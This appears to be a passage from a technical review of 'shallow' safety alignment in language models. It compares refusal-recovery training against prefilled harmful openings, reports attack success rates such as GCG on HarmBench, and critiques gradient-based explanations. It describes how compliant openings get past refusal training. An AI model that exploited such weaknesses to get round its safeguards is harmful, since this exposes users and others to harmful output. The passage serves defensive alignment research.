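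| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Partway, 25 | Partway, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from partway | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Models with ordinary refusal training failed about as often when harmful text appeared after they had been refusing for a while as when it appeared at the start of the answer. A model can begin correctly and still follow harmful text that appears later, so the lack of protection beyond the first few tokens is also part of the problem. Training models to recover from harmful text at the start reduced these later failures, but much less than training them to recover from harmful text partway through.

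The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B when harmful text appeared partway through a response. On Gemma, however, training the model to recover partway through a response protected less well against harmful openings than training it to recover from the start (13.8% versus 7.1% with 25 tokens).

These numbers depend on a crude test. An attack counts as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appears in the next 50 tokens. The test therefore treats nonsense as harmful and a stock apology as safe, which favours models trained to produce such apologies. A separate evaluation with HarmBench is more reassuring. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% on the original Llama-2 model to 2.5% after training on recovery from partway. That evaluation doesn't include the model trained on recovery from the start, so it can't show which kind of recovery training is better.

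### An explanation by position

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position. They argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilutes their gradients.

The idea that lateness alone weakens a token's gradient doesn't fit how transformers work. The loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers, and attention connects a token directly to any earlier one. The success of Qi and colleagues' remedy is also evidence against the idea. Many of their refusals began dozens of tokens into an answer, yet the model learned them from 256 requests, which should have been difficult if lateness alone weakened the gradient. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence consists of KL divergences and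 counts of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does.

One study interprets base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as signs of unfinished safety training. In harmful contexts it counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. But probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises the probability of one token has to lower that of another, and even a perfectly trained model would have base-favored tokens. The study also compared a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences don't come from safety training.

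The remedy works better than the explanation. For harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues penalized large logits on the 100 tokens the base model favours most. At the same time, they trained the model on mathematics problems to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The success rate of attacks that start the model's response with a compliant opening fell to 0.5% on Llama-2, 14.8% on Llama-3.1, 16.4% on Qwen3 and 44.3% on Qwen2.5, with little change in general ability.

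On Llama-2 they also tested the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues, which did nearly as well. The attack success rate was 0.8% with compliant openings and 4.4% after later fine-tuning on Dolly, and the second figure was the same for both methods. They don't report this comparison for the three newer models, where there was more room for one method to outperform the other.

### When later tokens no longer affect harm

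Reinforcement learning needs a separate account, because it rewards whole answers instead of exact words. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives one. If $h_t$ is the expected harm of an answer given its first $t$ tokens, the harm gradient from position $t$ is the average of

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big).$$

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero, so once the opening determines whether the answer is harmful, later tokens get no safety signal. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well the optimizer works.

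Real answers don't seem to be decided so early, although the mathematics is sound. After 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so later tokens mattered a great deal. The signal is instead small because, as Qi and colleagues explained, an aligned model hardly ever writes harmful openings during training. If it writes one in every 10,000 answers, the contribution of these openings to the average gradient shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

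Young proposes a penalty for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. In theory, the penalty raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount. Adding 5 to the log-odds would raise the probability of recovery from 0.01 to 0.60, but from 0.0001 to only 0.015. The paper has no experiments.

All positions share the same parameters, so training the first tokens also shifts later predictions, without making the model more likely to recover from a harmful opening. High KL divergence late in an answer is therefore weak evidence of deep alignment. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), models assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The paper reports that divergence stays high throughout, but its better evidence is that overwriting the decision changes how safe the reply is.

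### Missing gradients and opposing gradients

These accounts all concern the size of the safety gradient, while gradient conflict concerns its angle to the task gradient. Suppose one parameter controls how an answer opens and another controls whether the model recovers from a bad opening. If ordinary refusal data give a safety gradient of (−0.9, 0) and the task gradient is (0, 1), their cosine is zero, so projection would change neither. Alignment is still shallow, because the safety data don't train the model to recover from a bad opening.

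Adding recovery examples might change the safety gradient to (−0.9, −0.5), whose cosine with the same task gradient is −0.49. The task was already working against recovery, but this conflict couldn't be measured with the original safety data. Alignment can therefore be shallow even when the cosine is near zero, and better safety data can make the measured conflict worse. The cosine in the head scores of *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* omits gradient size to make heads in different layers comparable, so it can't detect a missing gradient.

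No published study appears to have measured the conflict between safety and task gradients by token position. The closest is *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared the gradients of preferred and rejected answers in a small GPT-2 model trained on a sentiment task. The gradients opposed each other at the token that determined the sentiment and agreed elsewhere.

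Softmax explains the pattern. If two candidate words each have a probability of 0.5, the logit gradients for choosing one or the other are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with an inner product of −0.5. If both answers then continue with the same words, their gradients agree on those words. Ten shared words contributing +0.05 each would bring the total inner product to zero, if products between different positions cancel. The cosine between the whole-answer gradients would then show no conflict, even though the gradients point in opposite directions at the one word where the answers differ.

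Some of the imbalance between early and late tokens may come from the preference data. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, find that the signal distinguishing a preferred answer is often concentrated in its early tokens. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, observe that explanations of fragile alignment tend to concern either gradient geometry or shifts in a model's outputs. Measuring gradient conflict at each token position would connect the two, but the measure would have to include gradient length as well as cosine. If the task gradients are equally long, a cosine of −1 at a safety token with a probability of 0.99 causes about a ninth as much first-order damage as a cosine of −0.1 at a safety token with a probability of 0.1.
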